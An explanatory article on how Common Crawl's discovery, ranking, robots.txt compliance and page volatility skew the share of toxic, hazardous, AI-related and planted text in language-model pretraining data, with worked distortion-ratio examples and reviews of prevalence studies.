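# Whether web-crawl biases distort the safety-relevant content of AI training data

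## How web pages become training text, and what a sampling bias is

Large language models are computer systems that produce text. They acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. Developers teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests only later, in post-training. Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the web. Programs called crawlers collect this text by downloading web pages and following the links on them to find more.

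Crawlers reach only part of the web. If that part differs systematically from the rest, the corpus is a skewed sample of what people have published, and the model learns from that sample. The text that matters for safety is text that plausibly changes how a trained model behaves, such as hate speech, instructions for causing harm, or writing about AI systems. A corpus may contain a larger or smaller share of this text than the web does, and examining the corpus alone won't show which.

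The main public source of crawled text is Common Crawl, a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on filtered versions of its archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. The developers of some prominent models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, published nothing about their training data. Evidence about Common Crawl therefore applies most directly to openly documented corpora, and only by inference to undisclosed ones.

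### From a link to the corpus

Suppose that someone publishes an essay on a small blog about a chatbot that gave a customer dangerous advice. The essay can reach the archive only if CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, comes across its address, or URL. That can happen through a link on a page the crawler has already fetched, or through a sitemap, a file in which a site lists its own pages. Many sites have no sitemap. In a mailing-list thread that Behrendt (2022) opened as *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote that sitemaps supplied URLs from about 12 million domains, against more than 30 million domains crawled. (A domain is a registered name such as example.org; a host is one web server name under it, such as blog.example.org.)

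Common Crawl keeps candidate URLs in a database called CrawlDB, which held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, according to Baack, who interviewed the staff. Common Crawl does not add every URL it finds. For each monthly crawl, the software ranks the entries mainly by harmonic centrality (a score for how close a host is to all others in the network of links), with an adjustment for how recently it last fetched the page. It then sets a cut-off in the ranking so that the crawl reaches a fixed maximum size.

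If the essay makes the list, CCBot still checks the blog's robots.txt, a file that tells named crawlers what they may fetch. A site can shut Common Crawl out entirely with two lines, one naming CCBot and the next disallowing everything. Compliance is voluntary under the standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, which lists rules that "crawlers are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Common Crawl does comply, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* give site owners the two lines to copy.

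CCBot then requests the page and stores the HTML that the server returns, usually without images or other media. It keeps at most 5 MiB per page, or roughly five million characters; before March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB. An ordinary essay fits well within the limit, but a very long document loses its later parts. The archive provides the stored page both as HTML and as extracted plain text.

Developers curate what Common Crawl publishes before training on it. They extract the readable text, filter it, remove duplicates and mix it with other sources. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 and found that only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures yielded at least 500 characters of main text. Ostendorff (2026), who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, writes in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM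 Pretraining Data* that developers then discard most crawled pages as low in quality. A developer can remove the chatbot essay from a crawl that contains it. But as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

Common Crawl deliberately leaves nearly all judgements about content to its users. Its director told Baack that removed pages "might be of value to downstream users", such as a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in some country. Spam is the exception, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler, and staff intervene manually when that happens. Hate speech that the crawler fetches therefore stays in the archive. If the raw archive holds too much or too little of it, the main cause is how the crawler finds and fetches pages.

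### How large a crawl is

According to Common Crawl's blog announcements, its monthly archives in 2026 have mostly held between 2.1 and 2.2 billion pages, apart from 2.3 billion in January and 1.97 billion in March. The July archive has 2.14 billion pages from 40.5 million hosts, with 603 million URLs that no earlier crawl had visited (Common Crawl, *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The July 2025 archive was larger, with 2.42 billion pages, 47.6 million hosts and 763 million new URLs (Çelikkanat and Vaughan, *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025).

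The number of hosts fell by 15% over the year, and the decline looks steady. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 40.8 million hosts, and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 40.2 million. New URLs fell by 21% between the two Julys, but that comparison alone does not establish a trend because the count varies widely from month to month. It was 479 million in June 2026 and about 700 million in August.

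### Population, sampling frame and sample

Survey statisticians distinguish the population a study is meant to describe from the sampling frame, which is the list it draws from, and the sample, which is the set of items it ends up with. *Should we trust web scraped data?* (Foerderer, 2023) applies these terms to data that researchers collect from websites. Indexing a site's pages produces the frame, and fetching them produces the sample. Common Crawl's frame is the CrawlDB, and its sample is the monthly archive. Baack describes the data as "samples of samples" because the CrawlDB leaves out some URLs and each crawl takes only some domains and only some pages from each.

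The population is harder to define. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web the archive covers. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied, "0%, to quite a few decimal places". He argued that servers now generate most pages on request and vary them with the visitor's cookies, country and other details, so the number of possible pages has no upper bound.

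A percentage is meaningful only for a defined population, and researchers have defined that population in different ways. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) used the pages that a crawler could in principle collect starting from about 150 German university sites. They estimated from the overlap between successive crawls that each crawl captured about 46% of those pages. Visokay and colleagues instead used Common Crawl as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web. That choice suits their purpose of tracking AI-generated text over time, but their percentages describe the archive and cannot show what it lacks.

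Common Crawl also calls its product a sample. It says on its statistics page that it tries to make every monthly snapshot representative and diverse, and in its FAQ it mentions "a randomly selected subset" of each site. However, Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that the highest-ranking URLs of a domain go in. Selection by rank is not random in the statistical sense, which requires every item to have a chance of selection that the sampler knows in advance. Rich Skrenta, the organisation's executive director, similarly told Allison that the crawler tries to skim "some useful cream off of the top of the frontier", meaning the URLs it has discovered so far. A sample drawn this way may still resemble the web in many respects, but the selection method does not guarantee it.

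Every sample differs somewhat from its population by chance, and over billions of pages such differences largely cancel out. Sampling bias is systematic because some items are more likely to be selected than others, and collecting more data in the same way does not correct it. Foerderer traces the bias in scraped data to three properties of web content. Content is volatile, so it may change or disappear before a scraper reaches it. It is personalised, so a server may return different content depending on who requests it, from where and with what software. It is also unindexed, so scrapers have no complete list of pages to work from and miss those that their links or keywords do not lead to.

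A crawler can miss a page because nobody linked to it, which leaves it unindexed, or because the site's owner refuses crawlers. Both make a crawler reach some kinds of pages less often than others, which is called coverage bias. Foerderer measured bias on single platforms, including a question-and-answer site and a computer game shop. The mechanisms he describes also apply to a program that crawls the whole web, but the sizes of the biases may differ.

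### Inclusion probability and the distortion ratio

To work out which text a bias favours, we need the inclusion probability, the chance that a given page ends up in the corpus. For the chatbot essay, this is the product of four probabilities: that CCBot discovers the URL, that a discovered URL makes the list, that the fetch is permitted and succeeds, and that the fetched text is kept during curation. Visokay and colleagues build their own sample from Common Crawl on the same principle, multiplying the probability of drawing a domain by the probability of drawing a page within it.

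Now sort all content into types. Let p(c) be the share of type c in the population and π(c) the average inclusion probability of its pages. Out of N pages in the population, about N × p(c) × π(c) pages of type c reach the corpus. Dividing by the total for all types cancels N and leaves the type's share of the corpus:

s(c) = p(c) π(c) / Σ p(j) π(j), where the sum runs over all types j.

The denominator is simply the average inclusion probability of the whole population, π̄. Dividing the corpus share by the population share gives the distortion ratio:

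D(c) = s(c) / p(c) = π(c) / π̄.

A ratio of 2 means the type's share of the corpus is twice its share of the population, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is half. The same formulas work if we count words or tokens instead of pages, which is often better because a model learns from text and pages vary greatly in length.

In an example with invented figures, essays about AI systems make up 1% of the population. If a crawl includes 5% of these essays and 10% of everything else, the essays' share of the corpus is (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 0.5%. The table compares this crawl, A, with two others.

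| Crawl | Essays included | Everything else included | Population missed | Essays' share of corpus | Distortion ratio of essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| C | 45% | 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Crawl B misses more of the web than either of the others but distorts nothing, because it misses both types equally. Crawl C captures nearly everything but still halves the essays' share. Common Crawl does hold only a sliver of the web, as is often pointed out, but a low capture rate doesn't prove bias, and a high one wouldn't rule it out. Paris, Paris and Baumann estimated a capture rate of this kind, 46%, for German universities. They derive that the expected overlap between a crawl and a uniform random sample of the same size equals the capture rate, however the crawler chose its pages. A lopsided crawl and an even one of equal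 size therefore have the same capture rate.

The size of the omission limits how much a crawl can over-represent a type. No inclusion probability can exceed 1, so no distortion ratio can exceed 1/π̄. A crawl that includes 90% of the population can over-represent a type by a factor of at most 1.11, while a crawl that includes 10% can do so by a factor of up to ten. Under-representation has no comparable limit, and a crawl of almost any size can miss a small type entirely.

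Chance also matters when a type of page is very rare. If only 200 pages on a subject exist and each independently has a 1% chance of inclusion, the expected number in the corpus is two, but there is a 13% chance that the corpus contains none. Giving every page the same chance of inclusion preserves proportions on average, but a particular corpus may contain a larger or smaller share of a rare type.

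Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano provide an example with fitted rather than invented values. They model a crawled population as a persistent core, which every crawl captures in full, and a shell of less stable pages, of which each crawl captures a fraction. For the German academic web, they estimate that the core is about 6% of URLs and that each crawl captures about 51% of the shell. The average inclusion probability is then 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.51, or 0.54, so the core makes up about 11% of each crawl and has a distortion ratio of 1.85. The two-part model is a simplification, and the researchers found signs that the shell is itself uneven, but the same arithmetic applies to any crawler that returns reliably to some pages and only occasionally to others.

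These figures are for single crawls, but developers usually combine many. One month's archive understates what Common Crawl has collected, partly because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). Combining crawls can also reduce a sampling bias. Suppose one type of page has a 10% chance of inclusion in each monthly crawl and another has a 1% chance. If the months were independent and the pages stayed online, twelve crawls would capture 72% of the first type and 11% of the second, so a tenfold gap would shrink to about sixfold. But real months are not independent, and a host that ranks low in one crawl will probably rank low in the next, so extra crawls improve its coverage less than this calculation suggests. Ostendorff compared hosts' centrality rankings in releases up to about 15 months apart and found rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, where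 1 would mean an identical order.

Distortion ratios multiply along the path from web to corpus, provided that each step's ratio treats the previous step's output as its population. If crawling halves a type of page's share and filtering then doubles it, the share returns to its original value. If both steps instead reduce the share to 0.7 of its previous value, about half of the original share remains. A skew measured in the crawl is therefore only a provisional estimate of the skew in the corpus, since curation can cancel it or make it worse.

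Unequal inclusion probabilities do little harm when researchers know them. Visokay and colleagues sampled all of the roughly 900 most central domains in each crawl but only a fraction of the others, then used weights to restore the proportions of the full archive. They could do this because Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in a crawl. No such index exists for the whole web, so a developer who wanted to reweight the corpus to match the web would first have to estimate how likely different pages were to be crawled.

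## What counts as safety-relevant content, and how much of it crawls contain

A distortion ratio describes one type of content at a time, so we have to decide which types bear on safety. Safety-relevant content is text whose amount in the corpus plausibly changes how safe the trained model is, meaning that an experiment, or at least a credible mechanism, links the text to the model's behaviour. A safe model here is one that does not abuse people, help them cause serious harm, mislead them or work against those responsible for it. Because the definition depends on a text's effect on the model, it may include a dry laboratory protocol and exclude a rude restaurant review.

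Six kinds of text fit the definition: toxic and hateful text; hazardous technical knowledge; writing about AI systems and how they behave (AI discourse); text that shows ethical reasoning or safe conduct; reliable reporting and the misinformation that competes with it; and machine-generated or planted text. These kinds overlap, and improving safety does not mean reducing all of them.

### More, less or some

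*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes toxic text as unethical statements that contain offensiveness, hate or bias, and calls toxicity complex and subjective. Developers may filter it out because a model trained on abuse can reproduce it. But a model trained on little of it may be poor at recognising it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at classifying toxicity.

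Others object that filters can reduce the share of toxic text at the expense of the people whom abuse targets. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a review that praised a drag queen character. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' overall error rate is probably lower, but the objection still stands.

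The case for limiting hazardous technical knowledge in training data is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone work toward weapons, reasoning that an attacker will struggle to extract knowledge the model never acquired. But biologists may want the same knowledge for legitimate work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps it in the corpus. Developers confine the knowledge to a small subset of the model's parameters during training, then release a version without those parameters and perhaps give trusted users the complete model.

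AI discourse ranges from research papers to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue that a model told it is an AI may act like the AIs in its training text, and their training experiments support this. Developers could remove text about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) or add text about AI that behaves well. Tice and colleagues favour adding text because they judge the extra benefit of large-scale filtering too small to justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful training data.

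People disagree about what ethical reasoning in training data should say, though few would object to having more of it in general. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports training models on synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals. A developer who wants a model to stay neutral about livestock farming might regard the same documents as a source of bias.

Even training data that favors reliable reporting over misinformation has to contain some false claims, because an article that debunks a claim has to repeat it, and a model needs to know the claim to answer a user who believes it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained models on documents full of false biology, hoping to corrupt any dangerous knowledge that had survived filtering. The false documents brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the models did better on the dangerous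 material than before.

Planted text is text that someone publishes to influence search engines or language models. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, give the example of Pravda, a Moscow-based disinformation network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Nobody outside such a network has a reason to want more of this text. But people can have good reason to want some kinds of machine-generated text. Tice and colleagues, for example, used language models to write the documents about well-behaved AI that they added to their training data. The effect of machine-generated text depends on its content and quality, so we can learn little about safety from a count of machine-written pages until someone sorts them.

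### Three hard cases

An archive of hate speech contains the same words as the forums it documents. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying a page as toxic if it promotes harm, topical if it discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and safe if it does neither. Under this scheme, an archive with commentary is topical. An archive that reproduces posts without comment is harder to place, because little in its text may distinguish it from the original forum. During pretraining, the model also learns to predict the quoted slurs as well as the commentary. The paper's own classifier made errors on pages that report hateful statements, and it found only 61% of the pages that experts had labelled as toxic in the hate and violence category.

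A virology paper can be both reliable science and hazardous knowledge. For example, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used to test for dangerous biology includes a question about published findings on the mutations researchers observed when H5N1 influenza spread through the air between mammals. Removing every paper on viruses would also remove a great deal of ordinary medicine, so O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on expert-labelled examples to separate hazardous biology from general biology. That boundary is a judgement, and other experts might draw it elsewhere.

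A novel about a rogue AI depicts an AI deceiving people, which is the kind of text that worries Tice and colleagues, but its human characters may also reason carefully about right and wrong. Their filter removes any document that names HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whether it is a novel, a film review or an essay on how real systems should differ from HAL. The experiments varied large bodies of text together, so they cannot show whether a particular novel makes a model less safe.

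### Distorted relative to what?

To call a corpus distorted, we need something to compare it with. Three baselines are in common use, often without being named.

The first baseline is the web as published, which counts every public page once. This is the population described in the previous section, and sampling bias in the strict sense is a departure from it. The second is the web as people read it, which weights each page by its visits or reading time, so a spam page without visitors counts for nothing. The third is the mixture that would train the safest model. Developers would choose this mixture if they knew the effect of every kind of text, and it would vary with the model's purpose and post-training.

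Luccioni and Viviano (2021) distinguished the first baseline from the third in *What's in the Box?*, an early study of undesirable content in Common Crawl. They acknowledged that the archive might portray society's discourse accurately, but asked whether researchers should want to train models on that discourse.

Topical pages, such as news reports about violence or advice on preventing suicide, show how much the choice matters. Mendu and colleagues found that such pages make up 3.4% of Common Crawl and 10.6% of FineWeb, a corpus that developers made by filtering Common Crawl. Suppose that topical pages make up 3.4% of the published web as well, that they account for 7% of what people read, and that the safest mixture would contain 10%. These three baseline figures are invented. Dividing each corpus share by each baseline gives the distortion ratios:

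| Corpus | Against the web as published (3.4%) | Against the web as read (7%) | Against the safest mixture (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (3.4%) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| FineWeb (10.6%) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, Common Crawl matches the published web exactly but has only a third of the share of topical text in the safest mixture. FineWeb has three times the published web's share, which brings it close to the safest mixture. A crawler's sampling bias can therefore help or harm safety, and so can correcting it.

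The real baselines are much harder to estimate. The prevalence studies below count pages or documents in a crawl or corpus. None of them weights pages by readership or draws on an independent sample of the published web, so they provide the numerator of a distortion ratio but not the denominator.

### Toxic pages in the unfiltered crawl

Mendu and colleagues give the most detailed figures for raw Common Crawl. They took a million English pages each from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4, an older filtered corpus, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each page. The prompt asked about five categories of harm and, for each, whether the page was safe, topical or toxic. These are the shares for Common Crawl:

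| Category | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Ideological harm, including misinformation | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Any category | 4.1% | 3.4% |

More than half of the toxic pages are sexual, and pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by six to one. The headline figure of 4.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how much hate speech the crawl contains. That figure is also a share of pages rather than words. The filtered corpora have lower toxic totals.

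The five categories only partly cover the six kinds of safety-relevant content. The illegal activities category includes guides to fraud and drug markets, but there is no category for hazardous biology, AI discourse, ethical reasoning or planted text.

To check the prompt, two experts labelled 491 pages. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels (the prompt's precision), and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they called toxic (its recall). The researchers then ran the same prompt on other models. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of pages a model flags for every 100 that the experts called toxic. GPT-4o flagged about 91, Google's Gemini 2 Flash flagged 72, the smaller Gemma 2 flagged 32, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 flagged 6. The prompt had been tuned for GPT-4o, which put the other models at a disadvantage, but anyone who reused it with a different model would have reported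 much less toxic content on the web.

Luccioni and Viviano's older figures differ even more. They examined 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 crawl and found hate speech on 4.02%, 5.24% or 6.38% of them, depending on which of three detectors they used. These figures are at least 20 times the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues report for toxic hate and violence. The gap could exist even if the web had not changed, because the older detectors looked for hateful language without trying to separate promotion from discussion. One detector counted terms from a list of slurs and similar words. It flagged 17.78% of pages with a threshold of one term per page, 6.38% with three and 1.16% with ten.

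### How a detector changes the count

The three 2021 detectors produced figures of similar size, but Stranisci and Hardmeier found a much wider spread when they applied harm filters to the same samples of Common Crawl pages and measured what share of the mentions of named people each would remove. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin. The list of sexual vocabulary removed between 1.6% and 4.2%.

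The disagreement is just as large among recent language models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments from news sites, of which human raters had labelled 7.6% as toxic. Given the raters' question and definitions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% as toxic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 27% as toxic on a 5% sample of the articles, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, labelled 57% as toxic on the full set. Comments are more quarrelsome than ordinary web pages, so these figures are not estimates for a crawl, but they show that a newer model's count is not necessarily more accurate.

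Simple arithmetic explains why detectors tend to overstate rare content. Let t be the true share of toxic pages, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that it flags by mistake. The measured share is then

m = r × t + f × (1 − t).

If 1% of pages are toxic, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 2% of the rest, it flags about 2.8% of all pages (0.8% + 1.98%). Most of the flagged pages are harmless, because harmless pages are so much more common. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a detector flagged 3.1% of posts from general discussion forums about AI, while human labellers flagged 1.8%.

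Such errors do not cancel out when we compare a corpus with the web. Suppose that hateful pages make up 2% of the web and 1% of a corpus, so the true distortion ratio is 0.5. The detector in the example would flag about 3.6% of the web and 2.8% of the corpus, a ratio of 0.78, so the hateful pages' share would appear to have fallen by less than a quarter when it had actually halved.

The calculation assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. Yue and Vance show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. People address each other directly in forums but rarely in encyclopedias. If a crawl captured a smaller share of forum pages than the web contains, a detector with this bias would find less toxicity in the crawl even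 if the true toxic share were the same. The detector must therefore have similar error rates on both sets of pages being compared, as well as agreeing with human labels on average.

### Hazardous knowledge and AI discourse

The closest thing to a recent count of these two kinds of content comes from blocklists, which flag documents that contain certain words. Both blocklists discussed here were applied to DCLM, a corpus developers had already filtered from Common Crawl, so neither count covers the raw crawl.

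O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Not all of these would help someone build a weapon, since the list includes "pathogen", a word that many harmless pages about food or medicine use. In a later training stage, which used more specialised data, the list flagged 9.36% of documents. The researchers' classifier rechecked these and cleared almost half, leaving 4.96%. They removed the 8.42% from the pretraining data without this recheck.

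Tice and colleagues flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, in their search for AI discourse. They accepted many false positives in order to remove nearly all of this discourse, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of the web that is about AI. They aimed to catch all 230 documents that they had labelled as depicting AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% partly reflects the ceiling they chose.

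The list's matching rules also inflate the count. Some terms flag a document on their own, including "transformer", which can mean a neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. Otherwise, a document must contain both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative or suspicious term, such as "dangerous" or "goals". The two can appear anywhere in the document, so a long article about warehouse robots that mentions a dangerous road would qualify. "Agents" together with "risk" is among the most frequent triggers, and both words could easily appear on an insurance site.

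A flagged document also counts in full, however little of it is about AI. One example from Tice and colleagues is a podcast transcript. The host spends most of the excerpt advertising a course on professional networking, and then his guest remarks that humans would be in endless conflict with an equally intelligent species.

If half of the flagged text were about AI, the true share would be about 4.7%, and if a tenth were, it would be 0.9%. Tice and colleagues do not report a precision that would let us choose between such figures. We also can't infer much from the total about the balance between favourable and unfavourable portrayals, which matters more for their hypothesis, though they describe naturally occurring positive writing about aligned AI as rare. DCLM contains only pages crawled before 2023, so it misses nearly everything people have written about AI since ChatGPT became popular.

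### Searching a whole corpus

A random sample of a corpus can miss very rare content, just as a crawl can. Altemir Marinas and colleagues avoided this problem by indexing entire corpora for search instead of sampling them. They indexed about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, and also searched parts of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages.

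Searches of the German text for 53 offensive terms returned an average of 7,590 documents per term. The terms therefore remain in the corpus after filtering, but the average doesn't measure how common offensive content is, because one document can match several terms and the researchers did not check how each document used them. The average may also be too low, since Elasticsearch, the search software they used, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default.

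Someone would have to read the matches to tell which are harmful. A search for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your mouth" found a shop selling a mug printed with the phrase. A search of FineWeb-Edu for "vaccines cause autism" returned a page claiming that Japanese data prove vaccines cause autism, along with a parenting site explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not. Keyword counts include both pages in the same total, although safer training data would have less misinformation and more corrections.

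## How short-lived and changing pages drop out of crawls

Volatility, the first of Foerderer's three sources of bias, makes crawls favor lasting text over short-lived text, because a crawler misses whatever an author changes or withdraws before it visits. Moderators delete abuse, so crawls presumably contain less of it than people post. How much less depends on how much faster abuse disappears than other text, and the best recent measurement, from Twitter, suggests that hate speech disappears only slightly faster.

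### Deletion, editing and relocation

The blogger who wrote about the chatbot's dangerous advice might later delete the essay, correct it or move it to another address.

When a site deletes an essay, its server normally returns an error code (404 or 410), so the crawler can't collect it. This is traditional link rot. *SemLink* (2026), which presents a link-checking tool, distinguishes it from cases where the server returns a success code but the content has become irrelevant, such as a placeholder page on a parked domain. A crawler stores the placeholder like any other page, so the essay's old address adds junk to the archive.

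Moderators often delete only part of a page. When they remove a comment on the discussion site Reddit, the site replaces the comment's text with "[removed]", as *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes. The thread keeps its address, and the replies may stay. A crawler that visits after an insult is removed can therefore collect the replies objecting to it but not the insult itself.

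Crawls can also miss a version of a page that is soon replaced by an edit. If a news site corrects a false claim after three hours, a monthly crawler will nearly always find the corrected article. Edits may affect more pages than deletion does. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2017 study of web references in doctoral theses, which found link rot in 23% of them and changed content in about 50%.

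When a page moves to a new URL with its text intact, a crawler that finds the new address can collect the text again, so counts of vanished URLs overstate the loss of text. But site owners don't always move everything. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a school in Tehran whose website moved to another domain, after which the older site's visible contents were gone.

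### How a page's lifetime affects its chance of capture

Suppose a crawler visits every T days, and someone publishes a page at a random time between visits and leaves it up for L days. If L is at least T, the page is certain to be online during a visit. If L is shorter, the page is online during a visit only if its author published it in the last L days before one, which has probability L/T. The general formula is

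P(online at a crawl) = min(1, L/T).

With a crawl every 30 days, a post that someone deletes after eight hours has a probability of (1/3)/30, or about 1.1%.

A crawl also covers only some of the pages that are online. Suppose each monthly crawl includes 10% of them, drawn independently each time. A permanent page then has a 92% chance (1 − 0.9²⁴) of appearing in at least one of 24 crawls. The eight-hour post is online for at most one crawl, so its chance is 0.011 × 0.10, or about 0.1%. The permanent page is therefore more than 800 times as likely to enter the archive. Better coverage would narrow this gap, but even if every crawl included every page online, the permanent page would still be about 90 times as likely to enter.

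The formula probably overstates the chance that a short-lived post is captured, because it assumes that the crawler already has the address. A post with its own new URL must first enter the CrawlDB and would usually have to stay online until a later crawl. It has a better chance if it appears on a page whose address the crawler already has, such as a long-running forum thread. Common Crawl also misses pages that are online only between crawls. It collected its August 2026 archive between 7 and 20 August, so it could not have captured a page that went up on the 21st and came down before the next crawl started.

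Foerderer measured the loss on a question-and-answer site similar to Stack Overflow. The operator gave him every answer posted between 1 and 14 June 2023, with the exact times of posting and removal, so he could calculate what a scraper would have missed at different delays. A scraper that arrived ten minutes after each answer was posted would have missed 2.1% of them, and one that arrived after eight hours would have missed 5.4%. The surviving answers had significantly higher ratings and were significantly longer than the full set. The site's moderators delete answers that are superficial or break its guidelines, but users can also withdraw their own answers, and Foerderer does not separate the two kinds of removal.

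These losses can raise the share of any surviving type of answer by a factor of at most 1.06 (1/0.946), but a rare type could disappear completely within the missing 5.4%. It is unknown whether harmful answers disappeared this way, because Foerderer compared the answers' ratings and lengths but not their harmfulness.

Crawls can also miss the better material because it disappears sooner. Foerderer gives the example of apartment listings, where the most attractive flats find tenants quickly and their advertisements disappear first.

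### How long ordinary pages last

Estimates of the lifespan of ordinary pages differ widely. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023, as *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* reports. Paris, Paris and Baumann found much faster turnover in their crawls of German university sites. They fitted the share of one crawl's URLs that reappear in another crawl t years later with the formula

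share reappearing = c × αᵗ,

where c is the share of the available pages that each crawl captures and α is the share of URLs that persist from one year to the next. Their estimate of α was 0.73, which means that 27% of URLs turn over each year and half are gone after about 2.2 years.

At that rate, only 4% of the URLs would remain after ten years, compared with 62% in Pew's figures. One likely reason for the gap is that the German estimate counts a page as lost when a particular crawler no longer reaches its URL, even if the page is still online or has moved. Using a single rate for all pages is another weakness, because some last for decades and others for weeks.

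Even the faster rate matters little for a monthly crawler, since a page that lasts two years is online for about 24 crawls. Link rot leaves fewer chances to capture such a page, but timing is likely to make every crawl miss a page only if the page lasts about a month or less.

### Which pages Common Crawl visits again

In *Question about the process of crawling*, a mailing-list thread started by Kim (2023), Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained how the crawler schedules repeat visits. The time until the next visit depends on the URL's score, the server's previous response, the file type, whether the content changed between earlier visits, and a random factor. If a page has not changed, the crawler waits longer before returning. If several URLs lead to identical content, the crawler treats one as the original and visits the others much less often.

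The schedule therefore favours pages that change. A news homepage may enter the archive many times in different versions, while a finished essay enters once and then less and less often. Common Crawl writes that it aims to concentrate on newly discovered pages and those that change frequently. This helps capture successive versions of a page, but it can't recover a page that disappeared before the crawler's first visit.

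Repeat visits still make up most of the archive. Nagel put them at about 60% of page captures in 2023. Common Crawl reported that new URLs made up less than a quarter of its June 2026 crawl and about a third of its August 2026 crawl.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano used 51 crawls from between 2020 and 2025 to try to estimate how many domains Common Crawl retains. They measured the share of each crawl's domains that reappeared in later crawls and the running total of distinct domains. The two measures gave different estimates of survival and coverage, which wouldn't happen if all domains were equally likely to survive and to be crawled. The reappearance figures suggested a more stable web than the running total did, because stable domains account for most reappearances, while new domains make the total grow.

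The researchers largely reconciled the figures by splitting the domains into the persistent core and changing shell described earlier. In both datasets, about 40% of domains were then in the core, compared with 6% of URLs on the German academic web. The 40% applies to domains in Common Crawl's effective population, which its selection policy helps to define, not to all domains on the internet.

They estimate that each crawl covers about 78% of domains, compared with 51% of URLs for the German crawls. In the model, a shell item with coverage c appears in c/(1 − c) crawls for every crawl that misses it while it is online, which is about 3.5 for the domains and about 1 for the German pages. If we take 78% as the shell's coverage, the average inclusion probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78, or 0.87, and the core's distortion ratio is 1.15, compared with 1.85 on the German academic web.

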